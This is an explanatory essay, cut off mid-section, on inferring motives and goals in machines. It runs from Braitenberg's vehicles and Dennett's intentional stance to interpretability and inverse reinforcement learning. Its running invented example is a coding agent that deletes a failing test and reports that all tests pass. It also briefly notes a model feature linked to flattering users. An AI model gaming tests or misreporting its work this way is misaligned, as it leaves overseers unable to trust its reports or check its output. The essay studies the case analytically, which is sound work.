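# Motives and goal formation in artificial agents: what can be inferred from behaviour

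## What does it mean to say that a machine has a motive?

A motive is the goal or drive that actually produced an action. People often explain one another's actions by motives, and they know these explanations can be wrong. A man who crosses the road may want to reach the bakery or avoid a neighbour, and the crossing looks the same either way. People also explain machines this way, saying that a chess program "wants" to control the centre of the board or that a chatbot "tries to please". Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have argued since at least the 1940s about whether such statements can be true and what evidence would settle the question. The dispute matters in practice because people often predict what a machine will do in an unfamiliar situation from the goals they attribute to it.

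### Two sensors and two motors

A very simple machine is enough to show the difficulty. In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments about carts. Vehicle 2 has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor on each side at the back, which drives the wheel on that side. Each sensor is wired to a different motor, and the more light it receives, the faster that motor turns. The cart has no memory, map or program.

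Its behaviour depends on which sensor is wired to which motor. In Vehicle 2a, the left sensor is connected to the left motor and the right sensor to the right motor. If a lamp is ahead of the cart and somewhat to the left, the left sensor receives more light than the right, so the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp. As it moves away, both sensors receive less light and the cart slows down, so it lingers in the dark. In Vehicle 2b, the wires cross, so the same lamp makes the right wheel turn faster. The cart swings left until it faces the lamp, and it speeds up as it approaches until it hits the lamp.

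Anyone who watches the two carts will want to say that one is afraid and the other is angry, and Braitenberg invited that reading. In passages quoted in course notes from the University of Sussex, he called 2a a "COWARD" and 2b "AGGRESSIVE", and added that both dislike the lamp. He then reversed the effect of the wires, so that light slows a motor. With straight wires, the cart (Vehicle 3a) turns towards the lamp and comes to rest facing it, and Braitenberg wrote that it loves the lamp. With crossed wires, the cart (Vehicle 3b) comes to rest facing away, ready to drift off towards another light, and he called it an explorer.

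Two choices about wiring thus produce four temperaments, and no part of any cart corresponds to fear or love. Other labels would also fit. Vehicle 2b and Vehicle 3a both turn towards the lamp, and 2b is said to hate it and 3a to love it only because 2b speeds up on the way while 3a slows down. An observer could just as well say that 2b loves the lamp but is unable to slow down.

### Why analysis is harder than invention

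Notes from Sarah Lawrence College describe a general lesson that Braitenberg drew from his carts and called the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". It is fairly easy to build a machine that behaves in an interesting way, but hard to work out the mechanism from the behaviour. This is partly because the builder follows a straight path from parts to result while the analyst has to search for one, and partly because analysts tend to overestimate how complicated a mechanism is. QuoteWise, an online collection of quotations, also attributes to him the stronger claim that nobody can determine the mechanism for certain without looking inside the machine, since many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour.

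The overestimate is easy to reproduce. Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson (2010) attached a pen to a robot of this type and published the line it drew in *From Bricks to Brains*, a guide to building such machines out of Lego. Someone who had only the drawing could write a program that redraws it turn by turn. The program would be long and would put all of the complexity inside the robot. In fact the robot was following a moving light, and the complexity was in the light's path.

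The same book describes a case from biology. Female crickets find a mate by following his song, and they can pick out one male when several are singing, so researchers had supposed that crickets have one mechanism for locating songs and another for analysing them. Barbara Webb and her colleagues built a robot with only four artificial neurons, two for hearing and two for steering. It headed for one song while similar songs played from other loudspeakers, and it performed worse when the experimenters altered the rhythm. The circuit had no separate part for judging songs, although it would have been natural to say that the robot preferred one singer. The experiment does not prove that crickets work the same way, but it does mean that behaviour which seemed to require song analysis can occur without it.

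Looking inside a machine can still mislead a researcher about what drives its behaviour. Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, built a Vehicle 2 whose two ultrasonic "eyes" sent signals to a network of living cortical neurons in a dish. Their algorithm chose which way to steer from the order in which eight of the neurons first fired, and the robot avoided obstacles without fail. They then imagined a researcher who did not know this and suspected that the total firing rate carried the information, regardless of which neurons fired. They trained a statistical classifier on part of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Using only the firing rate, it identified which eye had sent the signal with an accuracy of about 0.9. The imagined researcher would have concluded that the firing rate was the neural code, and would have been wrong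 because the steering algorithm did not use it.

This example was chosen to make a point, and a further experiment could have exposed the error. The imaginary researcher could have scrambled the order of firing, kept the rate the same, and checked whether the robot still steered. But the researcher's existing account predicted well and, by the usual standards, there was little reason to look for another.

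The downhill direction is also difficult, because fully understanding a mechanism does not make it easy to grasp what the mechanism will do. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* reports that a later book co-written by the cognitive scientist Jeff Yoshimi needed 250 pages of mathematics to set out the paths that these simple vehicles can take.

### How readily people supply motives

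Part of the reason the carts suggest motives so strongly must lie in the observer. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) provides the classic evidence. The two psychologists photographed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, frame by frame to make a film of about two and a half minutes. The shapes move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. The two triangles repeatedly collide. The disc goes into the rectangle, the large triangle follows it in, and the disc gets out. At the end, the large triangle breaks the walls.

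Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living beings, usually people and in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. One viewer described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

A second group of 36 women were told to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers cannot show how spontaneously viewers do this. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle as aggressive or in similar terms, and 33 wrote that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. They agreed less about the reason for the fight. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, while 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle's bad character. A third group of 44 saw the film in reverse, and although nearly all of them still described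 human actions, their stories varied far more.

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the film led viewers to which interpretation. They were not interested in whether the interpretations were correct, and the cardboard shapes had no real motives to identify. They concluded that a movement such as the disc entering the house does not reveal a motive by itself, and that viewers infer one from what the other shapes do before, during and after it. In the first group, 14 viewers gave some cause for that movement: 11 wrote that the disc was hiding or running for shelter, two that the large triangle had pushed it in, and one that it did not want to be with the large triangle. Context therefore strongly influences the interpretation but still allows more than one.

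### Purpose as feedback

A year before that study appeared, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tried to define purpose in a way that would suit machines and animals equally. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicts the position of an enemy aircraft. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admitted that "can interpret" is vague, and they tightened the account with negative feedback, in which the machine uses signals from the goal to detect its error and acts to reduce it. A clock does not qualify, although people design it for a purpose, because its movement heads towards no final condition.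 A gun does not qualify either, because hitting something is not part of how it works. A target-seeking torpedo does qualify, and by the same reasoning Vehicle 2b does too, because any difference between its two sensors turns it back towards the lamp. The account therefore gives a fairly clear sense in which a cart can have a goal. It does not settle whether the cart is hostile to the lamp or fond of it, and Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left the object's internal structure out of their method.

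### How current systems come to act

The torpedo's engineers chose its target and designed the mechanism that seeks it. Most of the AI systems people now discuss were made differently, and explaining how requires a few terms.

A policy is the rule that maps a system's situation to its actions. In Vehicle 2b the policy is a pair of crossed wires. In a modern system it is usually a neural network, a very large formula containing millions or billions of numbers that training sets, rather than a person. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, and the training process computes a number called the reward and adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward usually measures success at some outside task, but designers can also compute it from the system's own surprise or learning, an approach called intrinsic motivation.

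A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of it. It can write at any length by choosing a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece across an enormous body of text. They then use post-training to turn this predictor into something like an assistant, by having it imitate sample answers and by applying reinforcement learning. The rewards come from human ratings, another model's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly.

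A language model becomes an agent with tools when the surrounding software carries out some of its output as commands, for instance to search the web or edit a file, and adds the results to the model's next input. This can go on for hundreds of steps. Many models also write a reasoning trace, a passage of text before the answer or action that often reads like someone thinking a problem through. The same policy produces both the trace and the action, and the trace may or may not describe what caused the action, so we can't assume that it shows the model's motive.

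### Goal, drive, reward and motive

In an invented case, the program that calculates sales tax for a company's online shop gets some orders wrong, so one of the program's automatic tests fails. The company tells an agent to repair the program. The agent reads the code and tries two repairs, neither of which works. It then gains permission to change the test file, deletes the failing test, and reports that all tests pass.

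A goal is a state of affairs that a system's actions work to bring about, whether or not anybody assigned it. The company assigned the agent the goal of getting the tax right, but the agent's last steps look as if they served a different goal, a list of tests with no failures. Permission to change the file was an instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. A drive is a lasting internal tendency that gives rise to particular goals. If this agent tends to get rid of failing tests wherever it meets them, that tendency is a drive, and it will produce a new goal in the next project.

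During post-training, the developer may have set the agent tasks of this sort and given a reward of 1 when every test passed and 0 otherwise. The reward strengthened whatever behaviour came before it, but it does not follow that the agent pursues reward. A breeder who keeps only the best herding dogs will get dogs that herd, but the dogs do not herd in order to be bred. When the company puts the agent to work, there is normally no reward, because training is over.

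The motive is the goal or drive that actually produced the deletion, rather than any other that would also fit it. The goal may have been a list without failures, or a report that would satisfy the company. Or the agent may have mistakenly concluded that the test was out of date, and deleted it in order to get the tax right. An observer who sees only the deletion cannot tell which of these was the motive. The difference matters because an agent with the last motive would leave a test alone once someone explained that it was sound.

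### Three questions about one machine

Much confusion about machine motives comes from failing to distinguish the goal the designers assigned, the goals that fit the system's behaviour, and whatever inside the system produced that behaviour. Researchers can learn the assigned goal by reading the designers' instructions and the code that computes the reward, or by asking the designers. They can learn which goals would account for the behaviour by watching the system, preferably in varied situations. Finding out what caused the behaviour may require examining the mechanism or intervening on it.

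The purpose a machine was given, the goals that fit its behaviour and the cause of that behaviour can differ in any combination. A clock's makers gave it a purpose, but its behaviour fits no goal. The large triangle's behaviour fits jealousy very well, but two psychologists produced it by moving cardboard between exposures. The cause of Vehicle 2b's behaviour is visible in its two wires. The tax agent is much harder to explain. Its instruction is on record, but several goals fit the deletion, and the cause lies somewhere in a network that no one wrote line by line.

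Some philosophers would object that the question about causes is too demanding. Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In his view, a system that people can reliably and extensively predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, however it works inside.

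## Is a motive anything more than a pattern in behaviour?

Philosophers have given three main answers. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has whatever goals best explain and predict its behaviour. Their critics reply that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, and that a system has a goal only if the right sort of process occurs inside it. Other philosophers hold that a system's goal is the effect for which evolution, learning or a designer selected it. People who accept different answers can agree on every other fact about a machine and still disagree about what it wants.

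### The intentional stance

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) starts from a class of systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. His later *True Believers* sets out the steps. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, they predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. A person can play chess against a program this way without knowing its code. The program keeps track of the pieces and its purpose is to win, so if the player leaves a queen undefended, the program will probably take it.

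Dennett defended predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires with a story about a Martian who can predict human movements from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to buy wine on the way. An Earthling who hears only her side of the call predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by an enormous calculation, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him. In a passage quoted by Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett concluded that human affairs contain patterns that persist despite much physical variation. The husband could take another road or use another shop and still arrive with the wine. We describe these patterns in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and someone who had only the physics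 would miss them.

Dennett argued that a correct prediction is not enough to justify ascribing a goal. In his example, saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is correctly predicts that it will stay there, but the ascription adds nothing because everybody already knew the lectern would not move. His 1991 paper *Real Patterns* gives a more general test. A pattern is really present in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if the short description gets some items wrong. Ascribing a goal to a chess program passes the test because one short statement replaces a very long list of positions and moves.

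Under this test, two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and predict it equally well. Dennett accepted that there may then be no further fact about which of them is right. Such ties are more than a curiosity, because mathematicians have proved that many different reward functions can fit the same choices. But many ties break when the situation changes. If the tax agent wanted a list of tests with no failures, it would delete the failing test even after the company announced that it would check the test file by hand. If it wanted a report that would satisfy the company, it would probably leave the test alone.

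In *True Believers*, a realist compares having a belief to having a virus, which is an internal fact that an observer can guess at. An interpretationist compares it to having style or talent. Dennett wanted to keep something of both views, and held that beliefs are objective but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can see them. But *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, by Fodor and Lepore, quotes a passage in which Dennett sketched an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, although people cannot in practice do without the words. If that is right, "the agent wanted an empty list" may be an excellent summary of the agent's behaviour, but it does not identify a cause of the deletion.

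### Radical interpretation

Dennett's method assumes that the observer already knows something about the system's purpose. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how interpretation could start without such knowledge. In Lewis's version of the problem, which David Chalmers quotes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on. The difference matters for machines because only Lewis's interpreter may examine their internal workings.

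Neither set of facts is enough to determine an interpretation without some rules about what makes one good. Davidson's main rule was the principle of charity, that an interpreter should treat the subject as largely consistent and mostly right about the world. Lewis asked for beliefs that fit the evidence Karl has met and desires that make sense for someone with his history, which together give him good reason to act as he does. Interpreters need such rules because they can always explain the same behaviour by a different desire if they also change the supposed belief. A woman who puts salt in her tea may like salty tea, or she may think the salt is sugar. Lewis's rules favour the second explanation, since hardly anyone brought up on ordinary tea wants salt in it.

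The rules for interpreting behaviour conflict in the case of the tax agent. Deleting the test makes sense if the agent wants the tax to be right and wrongly thinks the test is out of date. It also makes sense if the agent wants an empty list and has no false beliefs. Charity about beliefs favours the second interpretation, while the assumption that the agent wants what the company told it to want favours the first. Stephen Stich made a related objection to Dennett, that people often have irrational beliefs and desires and a method that assumes rationality tells us little about them. An agent that deleted the test through bad reasoning would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

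### Block's lookup machine

The best-known argument that behaviour is not enough comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that a judge questions by typing for up to an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of conversations could fit into the hour. A large team with unlimited time lists the conversations in which every reply by the second speaker is sensible, and records the whole list on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

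When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the recorded conversations that begin with it, and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and it continues this way until the hour is over. The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, yet Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concluded that no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence, and that it also matters how a system produces the behaviour.

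Block claimed only that some kinds of processing rule intelligence out, not that a mind must work like a human one. He imagined Martians who behave like us but process information quite differently, and said it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. To show that the ordinary concept of intelligence already excludes some processes, he described a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, we stop crediting him with the moves.

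Block's machine, which finds its replies in a table of whole conversations, could never exist in practice. Block estimated that an hour's conversation might draw on 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and use about a hundred of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every logically possible case, so a machine that nobody could build can still refute one. That argument works against a definition, but it does much less to show that behaviour is poor evidence about real machines, because no real machine could store the table. If a system talks sensibly for hours about things its makers did not foresee, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

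Short conversations are weak evidence of a motive. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words, so any mention of a father could trigger a stock question about fathers. The program was about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

An interpretationist could answer Block by saying that the intentional stance is a strategy for dealing with things that can exist, so its users need not worry about the table. They could also count sensible replies only if the system avoids an impossibly large search. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the new condition is about the inner process. A third option is to accept that the machine has Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires, since they predict what it will type. That is consistent but hard to believe. Block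 compared the machine to a two-way radio, whose sensible replies belong to whoever is speaking at the other end. He noted that the comparison is imperfect, because the programmers never hear the questions.

Block's argument was about intelligence, and it applies only partly to motives. If the machine types that Bertha's nephew never visits, a judge who assumes that it wants company may predict its next few sentences quite well. But the machine produced those sentences by running a search, and the wish for company existed only in the team's idea of Bertha. The example therefore shows that a goal can fit behaviour perfectly without having produced it. It does not help to choose between the several real motives that might have led to the tax agent's deletion.

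Block reviewed two older arguments that different mental states can produce the same behaviour. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that a person who wants an ice cream will take one only if she knows what it is and has no stronger reason to refuse. What a desire leads to thus depends on the person's other beliefs and desires, and different combinations can lead to the same act. Hilary Putnam went further with the example of perfect actors, in which someone with an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain could behave exactly like someone in pain. In another essay, Block gave a smaller example, noting that the movements of throwing might be a dance to get ants off if they had a different mental cause.

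Interpretationists can accept most of this, because ordinary actors are not perfect. They stop when the audience leaves or the reason for acting disappears, and a patient observer will notice that they were acting. The disagreement is about an actor who would keep up the act in every possible situation. Block and Putnam think there is still a fact about what this actor feels or wants. A follower of Dennett will ask what difference that fact could make.

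### Goals from history

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske explained purpose in terms of history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept earlier animals alive and so helps explain why hearts exist now. For Millikan, this kind of selection gives a thing its purpose. Dretske gave learning a similar role within one animal's life. Through learning, an internal state comes to control a movement because of what that state has indicated in the past.

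The historical account easily explains failure. A stopped heart has failed because its function is still to pump, even though nothing in its present behaviour indicates this. *Does anything matter to an LLM?*, the abstract of a recent talk, argues that a naturalistic theory of meaning needs this possibility of success and failure, and asks whether language models have it.

History and present behaviour can suggest different goals. Dretske discussed bacteria with internal magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, steer them towards magnetic north and therefore down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet above the water, the bacteria swim up and die. An observer who saw only this experiment would say that they seek magnetic north, while someone who asked why their ancestors survived would say that they seek oxygen-free water and that the magnet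 has misdirected them. Dretske saw that the history does not fully settle the question either, because when the ancestors swam towards magnetic north they were also swimming away from oxygen.

The accounts conflict more sharply over an accidental copy of Braitenberg's Vehicle 2b. Suppose a storm in a scrapyard throws together two sensors, two motors and a pair of crossed wires, and the result charges at lamps exactly as the original does. An interpretationist must attribute the same goals to both carts, and so must anyone who identifies goals by wiring. On a strictly historical account, the scrapyard cart has no goal, because nobody designed it and nothing selected it. Many people find this hard to accept, particularly if they want to use goals to predict what a machine will do next.

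The tax agent has more than one relevant history. Its developers wanted a system that writes correct programs, but a reward for passing tests may also have strengthened tampering with the tests. A theorist who goes by the developers' intention will call the deletion a malfunction, while one who goes by what training selected may call it a success. Anyone defending the historical account needs a reason to prefer one of these histories before they can name the agent's goal.

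### Do language models want anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, split this question in two, asking whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They test for representations against several theories, including historical ones. A system can have one without the other. Block's machine has all the relevant dispositions, but nothing inside it represents what it is talking about. A network could also represent a great deal without having any steady tendency to act on it.

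Interpretationists have the least demanding account of motives. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They add that the view doesn't require consciousness or intelligence, so very simple creatures could qualify. Their paper is about how a model's words can refer to things, and they note that interpretationism offers a simple solution to a puzzle about how a model can refer to something new. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

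Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not be mental states, so that research can proceed without first settling that argument. We can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without deciding whether it has a mind. He calls the wider project propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system through its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is the case or having it as a goal. He argues that researchers need to identify whole propositions because concepts alone give them too little information. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to identify the attitude, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its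 goal.

His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In his simplest example, the log of a chess program lists the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move will win with a probability of 0.8, the new goal of making that move, and then the move. A similar log for the tax agent would show which goal came before the deletion, and could show the agent forming an instrumental goal to serve another goal.

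To log a system's goals, researchers need to know what makes an internal state a goal. Chalmers groups most theories of what a state represents around two principles. The information principle says that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, either now or in the conditions in which the system evolved or learned. The use principle says that a state represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour are directed at. The use principle leads to a rough definition of desire, in which a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers thinks researchers will probably need both principles, because the information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract ideas, and the use principle often allows several interpretations.

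Chalmers finds current methods weakest at identifying goals. One common method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact off a network's activity. Researchers have used probes to read the positions of the pieces from a network that plays the board game Othello. But to train a probe, they need cases where they already know the right answer, and nobody has a list of a network's true goals. Another method breaks the activity down into millions of separate features. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude models that is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers points out that this need not be a goal, because the model may flatter people without aiming to, as a person can without ever thinking about flattery.

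### Network, persona or agent

Even if there is a motive, it is unclear what has it. A language model can write as a helpful assistant in one conversation and as a liar in a story in the next, so no ordinary human motive predicts everything the network produces. Some users come to believe that a being with its own name and projects has emerged from their conversations. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, describes such a case, using the made-up name "Aura", and lists four things Chalmers has considered that people might be talking to: the model, the particular hardware running it, a virtual copy of the model, and the thread of the conversation.

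In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to the thread, a virtual entity whose memory is the record of one conversation. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not it genuinely has them. The entity can be real even if the hardware running it changes halfway through the conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which exists and works even though it runs on computers in many places.

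An interpretationist can attribute motives to a conversation thread, or to the persona that appears in it, because its behaviour is often what one can best predict. A historical theorist has less reason to do so, because training selected the network's weights, and a new conversation has no such history. A persona that recurs across many conversations is a better candidate for having motives, if training strengthened the network's tendency to produce it.

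When the model has tools, a motive may depend on more than the network. Suppose the tax agent keeps a file of notes, which the software feeds back to the network at every step. After its second failed repair, the agent writes in the file that it should get the list of failures down to zero. If someone erases that line and the agent goes back to repairing the program, then the goal depended on the file as well as the network, and examining the network alone would not have revealed it. If the agent still tampers with the test, the tendency probably lies in the network or in some other part of its input. It makes sense to ascribe a motive to the smallest part of the system that accounts for the action, which may differ from one motive to another.

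### What would count as evidence

Interpretationists judge a proposed goal by how well it can be used to predict what the agent does, especially in situations that nobody used to arrive at the interpretation. The company could tell the tax agent that the test is sound, announce an inspection of the test file, or give it a task with no list of tests. Each proposed goal leads to a different prediction about how the agent would behave. If two goals lead to the same predictions in every situation anyone can devise, interpretationists think there is nothing more to find out about which one the agent has.

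Someone who thinks the process matters will want to find the internal state that carries the goal, change it, and see whether the action changes too. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests of this kind to separate systems that merely appear to have goals from systems that store and maintain them. Interpreting such tests still requires looking at behaviour. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider the natural proposal that an internal state counts as a desire if it does what desires do. They argue that current tools for examining a system's internals are too fragile to show that a state meets this standard without grounding in the system's behaviour.

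A historical theorist will ask for the training records to see which attempts earned a reward, what those attempts had in common, and whether any of them involved deleting a test. On this evidence, two agents that behave alike could have different goals if only one of them learned from tasks that rewarded tampering. A developer could establish this history without running the agent again, but would still have to watch the agent, or look inside it, to learn whether it will delete the next failing test.

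## How much about a goal can be calculated from observed choices?

Davidson and Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out what someone wants. Engineers ask a narrower version of the question, which they can state exactly and partly answer. Reinforcement learning computes a policy from a reward, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning an observer knows the policy and tries to calculate the reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for an agent that behaves optimally. Here "reward" means whatever the agent pursues, whether or not any training process computed it.

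Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward from behaviour. An engineer who wants a car to copy a good driver can use any reward that produces good driving. Someone who wants to know the driver's motives needs the reward the driver is actually pursuing, which is much harder to infer.

### The rewards that fit a policy

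The observer starts with a model of the agent's surroundings, which lists the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The agent's policy gives its action in each state. In the simplest version, the unknown reward is a number for each state, and an optimal agent maximises the total reward it expects to collect, with later rewards counting for less. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

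Suppose a robot can be in a hall or a kitchen, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. It always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Let h and k be the rewards for a step spent in the hall and in the kitchen, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Starting in the kitchen, the robot collects k + 0.9k + 0.81k + … = 10k. Starting in the hall, it collects h and then goes to the kitchen, for a total of h + 9k. Its policy is optimal if starting in the kitchen is worth at least as much as starting in the hall, which means 10k ≥ h + 9k, or k ≥ h. An observer who assumes that the robot acts optimally can therefore infer only that the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the hall's, even after watching for a year.

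In general, rewards are consistent with an observed policy π if the action it chooses in each state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) writes this condition as (P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R ≥ 0 for every action a. R is the list of rewards, and P<sub>π</sub> and P<sub>a</sub> are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy and under action a. Multiplying R by (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> gives the value of each state to an agent that follows π. Each inequality rules out some rewards, but usually infinitely many remain.

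A reward of zero everywhere is always consistent with the observed choices, because it makes every policy optimal. The same is true of any reward that is equal in every state. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may act exactly as an agent with a goal would, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misdescribe some agents that have goals. Calculating a goal from choices therefore requires assuming that the agent has one. Measuring how strongly a system pursues any goal is a separate problem.

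Ng and Russell's rule of thumb for picking one reward from the many was to prefer the one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. If the penalty is small, the rule makes k exceed h by as much as the permitted range allows. This is a definite answer, but the robot's behaviour supports it no better than an answer in which k is only slightly larger than h.

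### Liking a place or liking to arrive

More reward functions can fit the same choices if the reward can depend on the agent's move as well as its state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied these in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because of a problem in reward shaping, the common technique of adding small rewards for progress to help a system learn faster. Designers don't want the added rewards to change what the system finally learns to do.

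One kind of addition to the reward never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. The first move adds γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>). The second adds γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>), but it comes one step later and so counts γ times as much, which gives γ²Φ(s<sub>2</sub>) − γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>). The two terms in Φ(s<sub>1</sub>) cancel, and the same happens at every later step. Only −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) is left, which depends on where the agent started and not on its choices.

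In the robot's case, let the original reward be 1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, and let the potentials be 10 and 0. Moving into the kitchen now earns 0 + 9 = 9, staying there earns 1 − 1 = 0, and leaving earns 1 − 10 = −9. The original reward is for being in the kitchen, while the new one rewards arriving, penalises leaving and gives nothing for staying, but under either the robot goes to the kitchen and stays. If the designer had added the 9 for arriving without subtracting anything for leaving, the robot would have earned more by going in and out for ever.

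*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a partial converse. Any change other than shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number may alter the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Within one known environment, more changes leave the best policy the same. For example, if an action has several possible outcomes, raising the reward for one and lowering it for another can leave the average unchanged. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order exactly when scaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution can turn one into the other.

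An interpretationist can say that the two robots have the same goal, described in two ways, because they always make the same choices. Someone who thinks the process that produces those choices matters will say the robots have different motives.

### An observer who can build the maze

Watching the agent in more than one environment removes some of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. An experimenter can test this by moving the walls. In their example, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4, which shows that y is rewarding and indicates how much the agent values it relative to x.

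The paper then describes what an observer could learn with complete freedom to decide where each action leads. The observer first runs a knockout tournament between the states, in which the agent chooses which state in each pair to stay in forever, until one is left as the best. A similar tournament finds the worst. For each remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent takes the gamble, the observer makes the odds worse the next time, and if it refuses, the observer makes them better. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best state, it values that state at 0.3, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

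Each round halves the remaining uncertainty, and the observer can test many states at once. For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of experiments grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). With a thousand states and an error of at most one in a thousand, about thirty experiments would be enough. Two ambiguities remain, because the choices never change if a constant is added to every reward or if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. Amin and Singh treat these as differences in units, like counting money in cents or dollars.

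Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best estimate they could get was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. The estimates were much more accurate when the observer used a series of mazes, chosen to rule out as many rewards as possible.

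This success depends on two assumptions. The first is that rewards depend only on states, which excludes the robot that likes arriving. The second is that the agent acts optimally in every environment, but real agents make mistakes.

### A strong wish or a careful chooser

Suppose an agent chooses between left and right 100 times and goes left 90 times. An observer who assumes the agent always chooses optimally can't account for its clear preference for left, because an optimal agent takes both options only if they are equally good.

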